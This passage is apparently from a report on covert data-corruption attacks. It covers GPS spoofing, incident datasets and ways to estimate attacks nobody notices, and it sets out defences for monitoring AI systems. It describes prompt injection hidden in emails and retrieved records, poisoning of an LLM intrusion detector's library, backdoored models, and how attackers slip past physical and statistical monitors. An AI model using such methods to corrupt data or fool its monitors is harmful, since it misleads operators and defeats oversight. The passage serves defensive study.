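Smugglers have a better reason than armies to be subtle. Before the war, tankers carrying sanctioned Iranian oil often reported false positions or took the identities of scrapped ships. Their crews can also switch off the transponder, but a ship that vanishes from the map invites questions, while one on a believable false course may not. These crews come closer to covert corruption than the armies do, although they are falsifying their own data.

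### Positions that no crew would believe

On the first day of the war, ships in the Gulf appeared to be at airports, on Iranian land and at a nuclear power plant. Humphreys says an experienced crew knows its equipment has failed when the chart shows the ship circling on dry land. Such spoofing falsifies data without deceiving anyone, so counting it as covert corruption would badly inflate the evidence for the claim.

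Interference with satellite navigation is aimed mostly at machines. CANSO's *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), guidance from the air traffic control industry's association, says that interference affects civil airlines but doesn't directly target them. States do nearly all the spoofing, during conflicts or while preparing for them. Spoofing also appears around politicians. Humphreys says the first spoofing seen outside experiments, in 2016, came from Russian transmitters near places that Vladimir Putin visited, probably to protect him from drones. Felux and colleagues detected spoofing around Macau on the day Xi Jinping arrived there in December 2024.

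Jamming also denies navigation to drones, but attackers may have reason to spoof them instead. Felux and colleagues say spoofing is generally more disruptive, because a false position can contaminate an estimate that combines GPS with inertial sensors. A jammed drone may stay roughly on course using those sensors, but a spoofed drone may steer the wrong way to correct an error that doesn't exist. A drone also has nobody aboard to notice that its reported position is implausible.

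This supports the payoff claim, but only in a narrow case. False data can do more harm than missing data when a machine has a good fallback but switches to it only when the data stops. Felux and colleagues expect interference to have its greatest and most direct effects where no human is involved, which is a reasonable warning about any automated system that accepts its inputs without checking them. But it doesn't show that the attackers value concealment. The United States jammed GPS before the Caracas operation, according to Scientific American.

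### Harm to bystanders

Implausible positions can still cause accidents. In May 2025 the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in the Red Sea and stayed there for more than five weeks. Georgia Tech (2026) says that the ship's position seemed to jump suddenly, which confused the navigators. Spoofing is a more likely cause than jamming, because Raymaker and colleagues found the same false pattern at the same location in January 2025, though Maritime Executive reported a widespread belief that jamming was to blame.

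A ship's AIS transponder also broadcasts its false position to everyone nearby. Humphreys considers this the greater danger in the Strait of Hormuz, which is 21 miles wide at its narrowest point and normally carries 130 to 150 ships a day. A captain may know where their own ship is but not know which of the circling symbols on the screen marks a real tanker ahead.

False positions can set off warnings that an aircraft is about to hit the ground. CANSO describes an airliner that received such a warning in April 2024 while coming in to land in clear weather. The crew abandoned the landing and climbed from 1,800 feet to 6,500 without clearance, although the published procedure was to stop at 2,000. No other aircraft was above it. CANSO also worries that pilots who get many false warnings will start to ignore real ones.

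CANSO says that current aircraft systems usually detect jamming and often alert the crew, but don't automatically detect spoofing. If so, that is strong evidence for the readiness claim. Felux and colleagues, however, report that most passenger aircraft have been good at rejecting false GPS data when calculating their position. The two accounts may be compatible, because terrain warnings and clocks can use GPS data separately from the main navigation system. Effects can last long after the attack. Of 397 transatlantic flights that encountered spoofing over the Black Sea in the summer of 2024, 10% were still reporting severely reduced navigation performance when they reached the Atlantic.

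### A drift too slow to notice

In June 2013, a team from the University of Texas at Austin spoofed the position of the *White Rose of Drachs*, a 213-foot yacht, and made it change course in the Mediterranean, according to NDU Press (2024). Srivastava, Srivastava and Vemuri (2026) describe how such spoofing can mislead a ship gradually, without alarms or loss of signal. The false movement looks like the effect of wind or a current.

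Suppose a ship is sailing due north and counterfeit signals make it appear to drift west at half a knot. The crew steers slightly east to compensate. Four hours later, the chart shows the ship on its planned line, but it is actually two nautical miles east of that line.

Broadcast data would be almost useless for detecting this kind of slow spoofing. The ship transmits the position on its chart, so anyone watching from shore would see a normal voyage along the planned route. Even if nobody corrected the course, the false position would move by only about 46 metres in three minutes, which is a long interval between AIS reports. Raymaker and colleagues look for ships on land, speeds above 60 knots, or positions more than 5 km from a model's prediction based on the ship's recent movement. Felux and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't identify a single aircraft that a military attacker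 is slowly steering off course.

The measurements therefore show that obvious spoofing is common, but they can't show that subtle spoofing is rare, because they would look much the same whether attackers used it every week or never.

There is little evidence from outside the broadcasts. Faragher says people have often accused Iran of manipulating the navigation of particular ships so that they would stray into its waters, where it could seize them. If the accusations are true, this would be covert corruption by a state with a clear purpose. An airline pilot told Hunt about displays that showed the aircraft up to a mile from its true path, and a business jet reportedly came close to entering Iranian airspace without clearance. Either incident could be a side effect of spoofing aimed at drones. Felux and colleagues say significant deviations by aircraft have been very rare.

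Subtle spoofing also takes more work. The attacker has to know the target's actual position, keep the false signals consistent with its movement, and avoid affecting everyone else nearby. A unit defending a city from drones has no reason to do this extra work. The trilemma's point about careful preparation applies again once the attacker wants to stay hidden, even though spoofing involves no break-in.

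### False time on aircraft, grids and markets

An attacker can also falsify the time and leave the position alone. If every counterfeit signal arrives late by the same interval, δ, each measured distance becomes:

ρᵢ + cδ = dᵢ + c(b + δ)

The receiver computes the same position as before and attributes the whole delay to its clock, so its time is wrong by δ. The distances are still consistent with one another.

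The best-documented effects are on aircraft, which use GPS time to stamp text messages to air traffic control. During jamming, CANSO says, the stamp doesn't update and the messages become unavailable. During spoofing, the ground computer may detect the wrong time and end the connection, and may do so again each time the aircraft logs back on. Both therefore leave the crew relying on voice radio. Ships also use GPS time to synchronise their clocks and radar.

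Power grids use satellite time to compare the phase angle of the alternating current at distant points. On a 50 Hz grid, the current completes 50 cycles of 360 degrees every second, so a clock error of one microsecond shifts the measured angle by 0.018 degrees. A shift of four degrees, as in one of the simulated grid attacks, would take an error of about 220 microseconds. A wrong clock at a single substation might still set off an ordinary bad-data alarm, because the readings from other substations wouldn't shift with it.

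In financial markets, false time would mainly disturb the record of who traded first. European Union rules require the fastest automated traders to keep their clocks within 100 microseconds of official time. A larger error could make a trader seem to have reacted to a price before it was published. This would confuse investigators and introduce errors into any model trained on the records.

There is no well-documented public case of an attacker damaging a grid or a market in this way, but interference meant for drones can reach equipment on the ground. Lo and colleagues placed a fixed receiver in Gdynia, about 90 km across the water from Kaliningrad, and it occasionally picked up jamming on two GPS frequencies. It detected no spoofing in the May 2025 data they examined. A substation clock on that coast seems at more immediate risk of losing the signal than of receiving a false one.

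## Incident counts and the attacks they miss

Airliners and ships broadcast the effects of satellite interference even if nobody reports it. A cyberattack, however, usually enters a public dataset only after someone notices it, recognises it as an attack and reports it. The main datasets record far more disruption and spying than data falsification, but they are also more likely to miss falsification.

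### Europe's count

ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, publishes the largest of these counts. It recorded 8,257 incidents for 2025, according to *Europe’s technology backbone is becoming a cyber target* (Pogorelec, 2026). Denial-of-service attacks made up 51.3% of them and unauthorised access 39.5% (ENISA, 2026). Most of the data came from public sources, and governments and partner organisations contributed some anonymised reports.

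By motive, 57.3% of the incidents were ideological, 29.3% financial and 5.9% state spying. The ideological attacks came mostly from hacktivists, activists who flood public websites with traffic. Such attacks are weak evidence about capable adversaries. The agency's previous report, *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025* (Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues, 2025), judged the attacks' overall impact to be very low.

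"Unauthorised access" describes how an attack begins, so the category could include intruders who altered records. The previous report gives the best indication of how many did. In that report, 17.8% of 4,875 incidents, or about 868, were intrusions. Of these, 68.6% led to stolen data appearing on criminal forums, and another 30.2% involved other theft of data or passwords. Only about ten intrusions had any other outcome. However, an intrusion in which someone copied a database and also changed a few entries would probably be counted as data theft.

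Hacktivists were also behind almost all the website defacements, which are integrity attacks but not covert ones.

The percentages ENISA reports depend heavily on what it collects. Between the two reports, the share of denial-of-service attacks fell from 76.7% to 51.3%, even though their number rose from about 3,740 to 4,240, because recorded intrusions nearly quadrupled. The two reporting periods overlap by six months, so such a large jump in intrusions probably reflects changes in collection or definitions more than changes in what attackers did.

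### Politics, rival states and damaged machinery

The European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC), a research project, is more selective. It tracks operations with political implications and, since March 2023, has also systematically recorded attacks on critical infrastructure (Bund, Rottinger and Zettl-Schabath, 2025, *EuRepoC Cyber Conflict Briefing*). Its *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents* covers 3,416 incidents that started between 2000 and 2024.

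*Cyber Activity Balance 2025* (Bendiek, Hemmelskamp and Rottinger, 2026) counts 179 operations against EU targets in 2025, down from 211 the year before. Of these, 41 were ransomware attacks, which are mostly the work of criminals. More than 69% of operations by actors of Russian origin included some disruption, up from 55%. This fits Sandworm's record, but the figure also covers pro-Russian hacktivists who could do little more than flood a website with traffic.

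One of the most serious incidents that Bendiek and colleagues describe is hard to classify. In April 2025, hackers took control of a Norwegian hydropower dam and released water for several hours before anyone noticed. They sent its controls genuine but unauthorized commands and, as far as is known, fed the dam no false data and put nothing out of action.

The Dyadic Cyber Incident and Dispute Data (DCID) comes closest to isolating capable adversaries, because it covers only incidents between rival states. Its second version lists 429 incidents from 2000 to 2020. According to the Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace*, 61% were spying, 28% were simple disruptions and 10.7% were more serious attacks that degraded the target. The last group includes both Stuxnet and malware that erases data, so the published shares can't show how often states chose covert corruption.

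Other datasets have similar gaps. The University of Maryland's *Cyber Events Database Codebook* (2026) lists motives including protest, sabotage, spying and financial gain. It defines sabotage as irreparable destruction and financial gain in terms of stolen data, so none of these motives quite fits an attacker who wants a system to keep running on false records. The database codes the type of event separately. CERT-EU's *Threat Landscape Report 2025*, which covers threats to EU institutions, groups spying with pre-positioning and attributes 38% of recorded activity to the two combined, compared with 30% for cybercrime. The grouping is understandable because an intruder reading files may look exactly like one preparing an attack.

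The narrowest count, from the industrial security company Waterfall and the news service ICS STRIVE, includes only attacks with physical consequences. In *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report*, Ginter, Hale and Walhof (2026) report 57 such attacks worldwide in 2025, a 25% drop that implies about 76 in 2024. (OT stands for operational technology, the computers that run machinery.) Ginter, in *Consequential OT Breaches Dropped in 2025*, reports that most were ransomware, while attacks by states and hacktivists nearly doubled. The industry commentator Dale Peterson (2026), in *Number of cyber incidents with a physical impact down in 2025*, considers the number very small and largely unchanged since 2022.

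Waterfall Security Solutions' *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (2026) includes false-data attacks among its notable cases, listing ships that ran aground or went off course. It recommends several independent checks on inputs such as GPS. A machine broken by subtle tampering would not be listed if its owner blamed wear, as Iran's engineers apparently did with their centrifuges.

| Dataset | What it includes | Total | Main findings |
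|---|---|---|---|
| ENISA | Incidents affecting the EU, 2025 | 8,257 | 51.3% denial of service, 39.5% unauthorised access; 5.9% state spying by motive |
| EuRepoC | Political operations and attacks on critical infrastructure, EU targets, 2025 | 179 | 41 ransomware attacks; disruption in over 69% of Russian-origin operations |
| DCID 2.0 | Incidents between rival states, 2000–2020 | 429 | 61% spying, 28% disruption, 10.7% degradation |
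| Waterfall and ICS STRIVE | Attacks with physical consequences in heavy industry, 2025 | 57 | Mostly ransomware |

The table appears to be evidence against the frequency claim. Criminals and hacktivists mostly steal data or stop services. States mostly spy, and most of their other recorded cases are simple disruptions.

### AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026

In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The attackers were using AI agents built for authorised security testing, often with cheap open models. The most prominent agent was Artex. In *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the journalist Alexander Martin (2026) wrote that the agents worked faster than human attackers and cost little to run, but exploited no new weaknesses and gave the typical attacker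 no new capability.

On 5 December the FBI warned of similar campaigns that had targeted organisations in several critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement, since at least October. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) describes attackers who automated several stages of a break-in, from finding targets to stealing data. ("Super Intelligence" is the US administration's official term for AI.) The attackers' servers held scripts for testing login pages and guessing passwords. Skinner (2026) reports in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

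Most of this activity was theft or an attempt to gain access, so it was neither an integrity nor an availability attack. But Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* that some of the British incidents caused downtime and others gave the attackers a foothold for later use. None of these accounts describes anyone using the tools to falsify a utility's or a bank's operating data.

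In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient but not to change their goals fundamentally. If that is right, AI should at first produce more of the attacks that are already common. But the NCSC found current AI tools noisy and easy to detect, and warned that later ones might be stealthier. An agent that spent months quietly studying a control room would be less likely to prompt a public warning.

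### Attacks on deployed AI

Records of attacks on AI systems themselves are much sparser. In an early attempt to measure such attacks, Kathrin Grosse and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2023). Some reported attacks on systems they worked with, which showed that these attacks happened outside laboratories. But practitioners can report only what they have noticed, and the survey predates the widespread use of AI agents.

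Public databases now collect such cases, but they don't give reliable rates. The AI Incident Database covers many kinds of harm, including accidents and deepfake fraud. MITRE's ATLAS catalogue focuses on attacks on AI, but it lists demonstrations by researchers alongside real attacks, so a count of its entries would partly measure what researchers find interesting.

In July 2025, a hacker slipped instructions to delete users' files and cloud resources into an official release of Amazon's AI coding assistant. Amazon said the instructions had not worked because of a mistake in the code. Like NotPetya, this was an integrity attack on a software update, and it would have caused an obvious loss of service if it had worked. The hacker told reporters the aim was to embarrass Amazon over its security.

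The next month, thieves misused access tokens from Drift, an AI chatbot that companies put on their sales pages. They reached the data of dozens of major organisations, including FedEx, Cisco and Google, according to Bendiek and colleagues. The chatbot was useful to them because it connected to other systems, and they did not need to change its answers.

Attackers can also mislead an AI system without breaking into anything. In its December notice, the FBI warns that they can hide instructions in an email, an invoice or a customer's ticket, and that an AI tool may follow them. It recommends requiring human approval before such a tool can make payments or change records. Fairly unskilled people could carry out this kind of integrity attack, but the FBI presents it as a risk and describes no victim.

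Nobody has confirmed that a state corrupted a deployed model behind a grid, market or supply chain, so the public count is zero for the systems that matter most to the claim. How much that zero means depends on what share of such attacks would become public.

### Correcting a count for attacks nobody notices

Outages attract attention. EuRepoC tracked 392 reports about a single attack that disrupted at least seven major European airports in September 2025. Boutemeur and colleagues acknowledge that this attention biases ENISA's data. They write that ransomware gangs and hacktivists often announce their own attacks, while spying campaigns typically become public between six months and more than four years later.

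A simple way to correct for missed attacks is to divide the number seen by the share that people notice. As an invented example, suppose a dataset contains 95 disruptions and 5 covert corruptions, and that victims notice every disruption.

| Share of corruptions noticed | True number of corruptions | True number of disruptions |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 95 |
| 10% | 50 | 95 |
| 5.3% | 95 | 95 |
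| 2% | 250 | 95 |
| 1% | 500 | 95 |

If victims notice one corruption in ten, the true figures are 95 disruptions and 50 corruptions. Disruption would then be less than twice as common as corruption, although it appears 19 times as common in the dataset. Corruption would be more common only if victims notice fewer than about 5% of corruptions.

That threshold is uncertain because it rests on only five cases. A true average of anywhere from 2 to 12 cases a year could plausibly produce 5 in one year, so the threshold could be anywhere from about 2% to 12%. Victims also miss some disruptions or keep them quiet. For example, the engineers at the Saudi refinery blamed a mechanical fault for the first shutdown. If half of all disruptions go unrecorded, the true number is 190, and corruption is more common than disruption only if victims notice fewer than 2.6% of corruption cases.

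The same reasoning can be applied to states alone. DCID's percentages imply about 166 incidents that were not spying. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 of these were covert corruption and that every open attack came to light. States would then have used covert corruption more often than open attacks only if fewer than about 3% of covert cases were discovered. That is possible for very skilled attackers, who presumably hide better than average, but it is a lot to assume.

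A similar calculation works for a count of zero. If each attack on a deployed model has a 10% chance of becoming public, the chance that 30 attacks would all stay hidden is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. An empty record is then fairly good evidence that there have been fewer than 30. If the chance of discovery is only 1%, the same record is about equally good evidence that there have been fewer than 300. The calculation assumes that discoveries are independent, which would be wrong if, for example, a single state carried out all the attacks with the same undetected tool.

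### Spies hide too

Secrecy alone can't explain why the datasets contain so little covert corruption, because investigators find many spying operations that were also meant to stay hidden. Spying is the largest category in DCID, and ENISA's 5.9% comes to about 490 recorded incidents of state spying in a single year.

This should have exposed some corruption as well. If one in twenty of those 490 intrusions also altered data, and investigators noticed one alteration in five, there would be about five known cases a year in Europe alone. Both rates are guesses. The public record contains far fewer cases from state intruders, which suggests that spies seldom alter data or that investigators almost never notice when they do.

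The second explanation is possible. Investigators who find an intruder usually look for malicious programs, stolen passwords and signs that files have left the network, all of which they can recognise without understanding the victim's business. To spot a false entry in three years of demand records, they would need a trustworthy copy and a reason to compare the two. The noticing rate of one in five may therefore be too high. Still, anyone who relies on this explanation has to argue that corruption is much harder to discover than spying, not just that both are secret.

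### Whether any count could refute the claim

A critic could object that hidden attacks make it impossible to refute the claim that capable attackers prefer corruption. Many known cases would be taken as support for it, and few known cases would be taken as a sign that attackers hide corruption well.

The objection is right about anyone who treats a low count as evidence for the claim, because the count would also be low if such attacks were rare. At most, the selection effect makes a low count weaker evidence against the claim. Defenders who rely on this effect also commit themselves to a detection rate, which other kinds of evidence can help test. In the invented example, they have to say that victims notice fewer than about one corruption in twenty.

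Leaked toolkits are especially useful evidence because they reveal an attacker's tools even if no victim noticed them. If capable services prefer to corrupt data, their collections should contain more programs for falsifying records and readings than for erasing disks. The leaks so far give this claim little support. Most of what the Shadow Brokers published was for breaking in and spying, although it included the clue that connected fast16 to the NSA or an ally. Files that leaked in 2024 from i-Soon, a contractor to Chinese state agencies, also dealt mainly with spying. However, tools for gaining access can also be used for sabotage, and a service may keep its sabotage programs elsewhere.

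Old malware is another source of evidence. AI now lets analysts re-examine archived files with far less effort, as it did with fast16. If they find more programs like it, victims have been missing a lot of corruption. If a thorough search of the archives finds only spyware and disk-wipers, it will be harder to believe that many programs like fast16 remain undiscovered. The search would still miss attacks that left no file behind, including most data poisoning.

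Retrospective audits could provide the most direct evidence if auditors chose systems at random rather than waiting for complaints. They might compare a utility's stored meter readings with independent copies, or check a model file against the version its developer delivered. If auditors examined 300 systems and found none corrupted, they could be about 95% confident that the true share of corrupted systems was below 1%, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. If an audit caught only half of all corruption, the upper limit would be about 2%. No existing incident dataset offers such an estimate, because they all start from attacks somebody has already found.

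Discovery delays also help estimate how many recent attacks are still unknown. Suppose investigators knew of four covert corruptions from 2015 by the end of 2018, and eight by 2026. A count of recent cases would then probably need at least doubling, because half of the known cases took more than three years to emerge. If nearly all cases emerged within weeks, recent counts would need little correction for delay. Real delays range from less than a day for the Bybit theft to about two decades for fast16, unless its victims found it sooner. There are too few cases to calculate a typical delay, and this method can't account for attacks that nobody ever discovers.

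Two independent lists can help with those. In another invented example, leaks reveal 20 corruption campaigns and investigations at victims' sites reveal 15, with 10 campaigns on both lists. The investigators found half of the leaked campaigns, so their 15 are probably about half of the total, which would be around 30. Five of those would be on neither list. The estimate would be too low if attackers who hide best from investigators are also best at preventing leaks. ENISA and EuRepoC can't serve as the two lists, because both draw heavily on public reports and are likely to miss many of the same attacks.

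## What the evidence implies for monitoring AI in finance, logistics and the grid

Ordinary monitoring would do little to catch covert corruption, however rare it turns out to be. Suppose an attacker alters the temperature data that feeds a utility's demand forecaster. The staff's dashboard shows uptime (whether the server is running), latency (how long it takes to answer) and error rate (usually the share of requests that fail). A wrong forecast that arrives on time counts as a successful request, so all three figures would stay normal. They would also stay normal if the attacker had poisoned the training data or swapped the model file.

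*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) calls this operational monitoring and separates it from functionality monitoring, which covers whether a system still works as intended. The report, written for NIST and based on three workshops and 87 papers, describes a lack of trusted standards for monitoring of any kind. Functionality is also hard to monitor because the correct answers needed to check a system's output often arrive late, cost a lot to obtain or don't exist. One workshop participant said it was unclear what to do after a monitor found an anomaly. The report is mainly about generative AI, and the shortage of correct answers is less of a problem for systems that forecast demand.

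### Checking readings against the physical world

An attacker who wants to damage a plant eventually has to send it commands or readings that don't fit its normal behaviour, even if the malware can hide from antivirus programs. Cárdenas and colleagues built their running-total alarm for this reason. Such an alarm needs a good model of the process, which engineers have to build and then revise whenever the equipment changes. It misses falsifications that stay under its threshold, although in the simulated reactor those were also too small to be dangerous.

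An attack is harder to detect if the attacker controls the commands as well as the readings. Anand, Nguyen and colleagues review the research on this problem in *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* and note that an attacker who also knows the system fully is provably undetectable. For example, the attacker could command a valve to close, calculate that this will raise the pressure by 50 kPa, and subtract 50 kPa from every reading. The readings would then be the same as if the valve had stayed open, so they would not trigger the alarm.

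Physical alarms can also monitor the wrong place. Anand and colleagues describe a reservoir system of seven tanks in which the operator wants a steady level in tank 6 but measures only tank 1. An attacker who tampers with the water supply can disturb tank 6 without setting off the alarm on tank 1.

A separate instrument that the attacker can't reach solves both problems. It could be a mechanical gauge that someone reads in person, or a level sensor with its own wiring. It requires equipment, maintenance and staff time. A second sensor on the same network helps much less, because an intruder who can falsify one can probably falsify the other.

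Operators can also check predictions by recalculating them. A utility can produce a second forecast with a simple formula on a separate computer and investigate when the two forecasts disagree by more than usual. The simple forecast will be less accurate, so this check misses small errors. The second computer also has to be isolated from the first, or malware like fast16 could falsify both forecasts.

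### Signed data and signed satellite signals

A digital signature lets a recipient check who sent a message and whether anyone has changed it since. The sender computes the signature from the message and a secret key, so changing even one digit of the message makes the signature invalid. If a weather supplier signed its temperature data, a utility could detect changes made in transit, but not changes an attacker made inside the supplier's systems before the data was signed.

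Digital signatures take some computing time, and someone has to manage the keys. Anand and colleagues warn that cryptography can delay messages enough to make a fast control system unstable. That delay doesn't matter for a day-ahead forecast, where the bigger risk is probably an expired key. The forecaster would then reject genuine data, causing an outage without an attacker.

Europe's Galileo satellites now sign their navigation data. The service, called OSNMA, has been operational since July 2025 and is free to anyone with a suitable receiver, according to EUSPA's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA)*. It works roughly as follows:

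1. The satellite broadcasts its navigation data with a short code that it computed from the data and a secret key.
2. The receiver stores both.
3. About 30 seconds later, the satellite publishes the key.
4. The receiver confirms that the key is genuine, recomputes the code and compares it with the stored one.

To pass off a forged message as genuine, an attacker would need the key before it is published. The receiver has to reject messages forged after that, so it needs the approximate time from another source, accurate to between 30 and 300 seconds (Fernandez Hernandez, 2025, *Galileo OSNMA*).

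In *OSNMA*, Pirsiavash, Broumandan and Kennedy describe tests of Galileo's message authentication service, which they ran for the receiver maker Hexagon. The receiver could authenticate 99.87% of messages with a clear view of the sky, but less than 79% in downtown Calgary. Nearly all the rest went unchecked because tall buildings had interrupted the signal and the receiver lacked the data for the check. A delivery company therefore can't treat every unchecked message in a city as an attack, though it could reasonably treat a failed check as one, because failures were rare in normal use.

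The service authenticates the content of the message, but a receiver calculates its position from when the signals arrive, so an attacker can record genuine signals and rebroadcast them with a slight delay. At a Norwegian test event in 2023, Pirsiavash and colleagues saw their receiver accept such signals as authentic while computing a false position. They say the attacker has to keep the delay to perhaps a few milliseconds to avoid detection. Even a delay well under a millisecond could distort phase angle measurements on a power grid. EUSPA plans another service to protect the distance measurements themselves, and also plans to extend authentication to GPS data.

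GPS World's *Signal authentication is not navigation integrity* adds that authentication happens at intervals, while a receiver reports positions several times a second. It recommends that receivers report how long ago the last successful check was, and output no position when the evidence is too weak. Other software must not then substitute the last valid position without flagging it, as the water-tank controller did with its last reading.

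### Checking the model itself

The simplest check on a model file is a fingerprint, a short number computed from the file's entire contents. The developer signs the fingerprint, and the utility recomputes it each time the model starts. This takes almost no computing time and catches a swapped or edited model, because any change to the file produces a different fingerprint. It misses poisoning, because a developer who trains on poisoned records will unknowingly sign a poisoned model. Signing the training records as they come off the meters would help detect later edits, but not readings that were wrong when the meter recorded them.

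Test inputs with known answers cover more of the system. Staff can save the inputs from 200 past days, record what the approved model predicted for each, and rerun them every night. A change in the answers points to a fault in the model file, the surrounding software or the hardware. The test doesn't use live inputs, so it would miss false temperature readings. It would also usually miss tampering that affects very few inputs. A set of 200 random tests is almost certain to detect tampering that affects one input in 20, but has only about a 2% chance of detecting tampering that affects one in 10,000. Staff also have to approve a new set of answers after each retraining, and if someone has poisoned the new model, staff will be approving the poisoned model's answers.

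Backdoor scans search for an unknown trigger, often by looking for a small change to the input that swings the output far more than it should. The search takes a lot of computation and works best when the scanner's makers have guessed the general form of the trigger. Because a backdoor can look like a genuine pattern, a clean scan is only weak reassurance. A utility would probably gain more from controlling who can add to its training records. A bank that downloads a large model from an outside developer can't control the model's training data, so it has a better reason to pay for a scan.

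### Comparing decisions with what happened

An operator can judge a model by its results without knowing how it was corrupted. For each decision, the operator records the inputs, the model's output and the action taken, then adds the outcome once it is known. Persistent errors in one direction deserve more attention than large errors that cancel out. Separately checking the days or customers where an error would be most expensive also helps, because targeted poisoning barely changes the average error.

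The main drawback of checking predictions against outcomes is delay. Demand forecasts take a day to check and delivery times perhaps a week, but a bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. Some outcomes never appear. If a corrupted credit model rejects good applicants, the bank won't learn that they would have repaid unless it lends to a few of the people the model turns down and accepts the extra losses.

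A decision can also change the outcome that the operator later uses to judge it. If a low forecast led the utility to disconnect customers, the records have to include the disconnections, or the forecast will look more accurate than it was.

### Why independence matters more than the number of checks

In August 2024, every aircraft on one sector's radar display at a control centre near a conflict zone jumped back to an earlier position for about five seconds, and two vanished. CANSO says engineers traced the problem to three of the centre's five radars, which took their time from satellite navigation. The kind of interference that spoofs an aircraft's position had also reached, through their clocks, the radars that would be an obvious way to check that position. The engineers switched the radars to their internal clocks and synchronised them with another time source on the ground.

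CANSO also warns that automation increasingly relies on satellite navigation, even in systems meant to replace it during interference. The dependence extends beyond aviation, since transport, finance, telecommunications and energy all use satellite position or time, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo OSNMA Info Note*.

If a check misses 10% of attacks, two fully independent checks of this quality would both miss only 1%. But if half of each check's misses occur because the attacker has corrupted a data feed that both checks use, together they miss just over 5%, and adding more checks on the same feed cannot bring the figure below 5%. The operator would do better to spend the money for a third check on a different source of data.

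Two forecasting models from different companies may use the same weather data or be adapted from the same base model without the utility that owns them realising it. A backdoor in the base model could survive in both. Before paying for a second model as a cross-check, a utility should find out where each supplier gets its data, software and base model, and who can change them.

### Monitors that an attacker can corrupt

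If a monitor uses AI, attackers can also target its training data and inputs. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (Apurba, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model that classifies network traffic by looking up similar traffic in a library of past cases. The simulated attacker added records of real attacks to the library and labelled them harmless. The defence compared each record's content with its label and ranked suspicious records lower.

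When 1% of the library was poisoned, the defended system performed as well as it had with clean data. When 30% was poisoned, it kept only 57% of its normal performance. The paper treats the lower poisoning rates as more realistic, because an organisation that controls its library well would rarely let an outsider write 30% of it.

A second attack hid instructions to the model in a retrieved record. This changed the verdict in 35% to 55% of cases when the model looked up a single record, but in at most 2.4% when it looked up several and the attacker had tampered with only one.

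The language model was also a much weaker detector than older methods. With no attack on the library, it scored 0.27 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while a conventional classifier scored 0.68 on the same test cases. Apurba and colleagues suggest using the two together, with the language model explaining incidents. Any learned monitor should also be paired with physical limits that engineers write into the controller. These limits can't adapt, so an attacker can't gradually train them to accept bad readings.

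### Twelve false alarms a day

Suppose a company checks 500 data feeds every hour, and each check has a 0.1% chance of raising a false alarm. That makes 12,000 checks and 12 false alarms a day, or about 4,380 false alarms a year. If the company is attacked once a year and the monitor raises one alarm for the attack, only one alarm in 4,381 is real. At 20 minutes each, the false alarms would take 1,460 hours a year to investigate, which is most of a full-time job.

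Specialists call this the base-rate problem because the result depends on how rare attacks are as well as on how good the monitor is. When attacks are rare, a monitor can be highly accurate without detecting any of them. In the traffic data that Apurba and colleagues used, 97.47% of records were harmless, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would have been 97.47% accurate.

The company can reduce the burden by changing its criteria for investigating. The figures below assume that false alarms are independent.

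| When staff investigate | False alarms a year | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| After any alarm | 4,380 | Staff may stop paying attention |
| After two consecutive alarms from one feed | 4.4 | Adds an hour's delay |
| After three alarms from one feed in a day | 0.4 | Misses brief attacks |
| When two independent checks raise an alarm together | 4.4 | Misses attacks that either check misses |
| After any alarm from the 20 most important feeds | 175 | Leaves 480 feeds unwatched |

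In practice, these reductions would be smaller, because false alarms tend to come in groups. A failing sensor might raise one every hour until somebody replaces it. If half of all false alarms were immediately followed by another, staff would still go out about 2,200 times a year under the second rule. Two checks that share a feed have the same weakness, since a single glitch sets off both.

Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but makes attacks easier to hide. Often the better answer is to make alarms less disruptive to handle, as in the simulated reactor. A forecaster could switch to last week's demand curve for an hour while a program gathers evidence, with staff stepping in only if the problem continues. Before automating this switch, a company should test how much damage the fallback could do, because an attacker might set off alarms on purpose to force it.

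### Ordinary faults that look like attacks

Real errors can occur without an attacker. A faulty chip, for example, can return a wrong result without crashing or reporting a problem. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) cites an analysis by Meta that found such silent corruption on about one machine in 1,000, and says it can be expected every one to two weeks in large AI training runs. It also cites a study of 1.53 million disk drives over 41 months, in which the drives returned data that failed its integrity check more than 400,000 times. In 30,000 of those cases, the storage controller missed the error and only a later scan found it.

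*Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) measured how often chips known to be defective produce wrong outputs. The median for ordinary processors was 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 51 days. For chips running AI training, it was about one every 45 days. A rough estimate using Meta's figures as well is that a data centre with 100,000 machines would have about 100 defective ones. If each had one bad processor, they would produce around two wrong outputs a day. A utility with 20 servers would probably have no defective machines.

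A large operator always has innocent explanations for a wrong answer, such as chip errors. These help hide deliberate corruption, just as centrifuges that often broke on their own helped hide Stuxnet. But chip errors tend to recur on the same machine, so repeating the calculation on different hardware usually identifies them. They are also unlikely to keep favouring the same customer or trader.

Drift is hard to tell apart from slow poisoning because both can make a model gradually less accurate. Drift happens as the world changes, for example when households install heat pumps and use more electricity on cold days. The usual remedy is to retrain on recent data, but this helps an attacker who has poisoned that data.

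Keeping an old copy of the model can help operators work out why it is making errors. If the old and new versions make similar errors on current inputs, the world has probably changed or the inputs are false. If only the new version does badly, the retraining is the more likely cause. The comparison won't reveal poisoning that began before the old copy was made.

### The grid has physics on its side

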